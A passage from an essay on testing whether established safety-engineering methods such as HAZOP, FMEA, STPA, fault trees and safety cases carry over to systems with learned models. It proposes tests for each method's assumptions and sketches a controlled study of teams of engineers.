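| 4. Accurate but challengeable | Competent experts can still disagree | Experts dispute which data to include |
| Ω. Ideal | No systematic uncertainty remains, which is impossible in practice | None |

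The most extreme example in their experience involves the third-level flaw. Analysts calculated a failure probability of 10⁻⁷² for a mechanical container because they assumed that its twelve bolts would fail independently. A one-in-a-million chance of failure for each bolt would give exactly that figure, but a single badly made batch could weaken all twelve.

The scale works just as well for AI. If analysts calculate that bit flips in the factory vehicle's computer cause 0.2 dangerous failures per billion hours and present this as the risk from the whole computer, they have ignored the network's errors, and their analysis only reaches level 2. Another level 2 flaw is assuming that a system is safe whenever it behaves as designed. The scale is untested, though, and Rae and colleagues call it a hypothesis.

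Established safety techniques were hardly validated in their original fields, so supporters of reuse can't cite earlier validation as evidence. Lack of proof alone isn't a good reason to reject a technique for AI either, since that would also rule it out for chemical plants. The main difference between AI and older applications is that aircraft and trains have long service records and learned models mostly don't, so engineers need to test the techniques more directly on learned models.

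### What would count for each technique

Each technique relies on a different assumption, so no single experiment could show which ones practitioners can reuse. The table lists a suggested test for each.

| Technique | Assumption to check | Result that would support reuse | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates for the computer | Injected faults resemble real ones | Defective chips cause the predicted kinds of error at about the predicted rate | The protections catch nearly all injected faults but far fewer real ones |
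| Fault tree with a model error rate | People and surroundings in service resemble those in the tests | The network misses people about as often as predicted | The observed rate is well outside the predicted range |
| Two detectors | They miss different people | The second marks nearly everyone the first missed | Both usually miss the same people |
| HAZOP, FMEA and STPA | The team can think of the deviations that matter | Independent teams find most of the known hazards | All the teams overlook the same ones |
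| Rules graded by integrity level | Stricter rules reduce errors | Networks developed under stricter rules make fewer errors in independent tests | The rules make no difference |
| Safety case | Reviewers can recognise a bad argument | Reviewers find most of the flaws that researchers have planted | They accept flawed cases as readily as sound ones |

Engineers can't check every assumption before a system enters service. The National Academies point out that a detector for unfamiliar objects is valid only if its training data vary in all the important ways that future objects will, and nobody can confirm that in advance. For such assumptions, the evidence has to include a plan for checking them once the system is in service and a limit at which the manufacturer stops the vehicles.

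Agreement between teams is cheap to measure. Suppose one team lists 30 hazards for the factory vehicle, another lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the total number of hazards would be about

30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Together the teams have found 36, so about four are probably still missing. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way.

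The National Academies regard good agreement between independent teams as an important sign that requirements are valid, but it is better evidence that the method is repeatable than that the list is complete. If both teams learned HAZOP from the same course and neither thinks of people crouching, their lists may agree almost perfectly, and the formula will then put the number of missing items at or near zero. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two lists have little in common, at least one must be far from complete.

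To measure completeness, researchers need hazards that they know about and the teams don't. They can plant some, for example by removing every picture of a crouching worker from the training data. They can also choose a system that has already been in service, give the teams only the documents that existed before its launch, and check whether the teams find the hazards behind later incidents. A good test would use both methods, because researchers can plant only the hazards they think of, and incident records include only what people noticed and wrote down.

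If a team using HAZOP finds 60 percent of the known hazards, that figure means little without a comparison. If teams using a method designed for AI find 62 percent, most companies should stay with HAZOP. If teams using no method find 58 percent, HAZOP may add almost nothing to what competent people would think of without it. Rae and colleagues also mention a finer measure, proposed by Alexander and Kelly, which counts the separate chains of causes that each analysis reveals.

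Practitioners can test predicted failure rates by comparing them with recorded events. Accidents are too rare for this, but the events that precede them may be common enough. In the earlier example, each vehicle's network missed about one person a year. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles should therefore record about 80 misses a month, if a laser scanner stops the vehicle each time and someone checks the pictures. If the fleet recorded 800, the manufacturer would know within a month that the estimate was ten times too low, whereas few nuclear plants could test their estimates so quickly.

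Studies should also report what a technique costs. Few figures exist, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports that in a Google pilot on service reliability, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That looks like very good value, but the engineers made this judgement after the incidents, and no second team tried another method for the same length of time. Researchers should record training hours separately from analysis hours, because a company pays for most of the training only once.

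### A feasible study

This study design is a sketch, and its numbers are illustrative. Researchers recruit 36 teams of three engineers, each with at least one member who has worked on machine learning, and randomly assign twelve teams to each of three groups. The first group uses ordinary HAZOP followed by FMEA. The second uses a method designed for AI, perhaps HAZOP with new guide words and the 22 entries from Pereira and Thomas. The third gets the same documents and time but no method.

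The four systems are a factory vehicle, a program that recommends drug doses, a camera that reads railway signals, and a language model that answers maintenance questions. Each has 20 known hazards, some planted and some taken from unpublished incident records, so that nobody can remember them from the news. Ten involve errors of the learned model, and the other ten involve hardware, ordinary software and the people who use the system. Each team spends one day on training and three days on each of two systems.

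Assessors who don't know which method a team used compare its list with the known hazards. They give separate marks for the general hazard and for the conditions that cause it, because almost any team will write "the vehicle does not detect a person", but only some will add "when the person is crouching". If the old methods do well on the first mark and badly on the second, engineers could keep them for designing safeguards but would need another way to plan their tests. The assessors also count entries that are duplicates or could not happen, since a team could otherwise score well by writing down everything.

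Each team would face 20 hazards that involve model errors. If scores among teams using the same method have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the study would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 18 points between two methods. It could therefore show that ordinary HAZOP is much worse than the other method, but not that the two are equally good, because the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 13 points. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 70 teams for each method.

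The work adds up to 756 person-days, or about three and a half years for one person. A regulator or a group of manufacturers could afford that, but recruiting engineers could be harder than paying for their time. At the response rate Martelaro and colleagues had for half-hour interviews, the researchers would have to approach about 500 engineers to recruit 108, each of whom would have to give up seven days. Employers would probably want to be paid and to stay anonymous in the results.

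The choice of hazards could also bias the outcome. If machine learning experts plant the hazards, and similar experts wrote the guide words for the AI-specific method, that method will have an unfair advantage. Researchers should therefore report results for planted hazards and real incidents separately. They should also publish their success criteria before the first team starts, and none of them should have invented any of the methods.

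### False confidence and lost knowledge

Until such a study exists, engineers still have to decide what to do with the old techniques, and one danger is false confidence. Suppose a HAZOP of the factory vehicle finds 12 of 20 hazards. The list is useful if the manufacturer deals with those 12 and keeps looking for others, but it does harm if a manager assumes that a thick report in a familiar format is complete and cancels the tests that would have revealed the other eight.

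If the manufacturer discarded the techniques, it would lose a practised way to find single points of failure in the brakes and the power supply, and its regulator would have to learn to judge a new method. The replacement might not be any better. The weaknesses of the existing techniques are known, and switching to a method whose weaknesses are not would not clearly make anyone safer.

Using a technique to find hazards requires less evidence than using it to argue that no serious hazards remain. When a technique reveals a real hazard, the team can confirm it directly, whether the technique finds 40 or 90 percent of all hazards. Modest evidence is therefore enough to justify this use, as long as it doesn't take too much time from other work. But an argument that no serious hazards remain depends on what percentage the technique finds, and nobody yet knows that for a system with a learned model.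 A regulator could apply this distinction now by accepting a HAZOP as grounds for adding a laser scanner to a vehicle but not for removing one.
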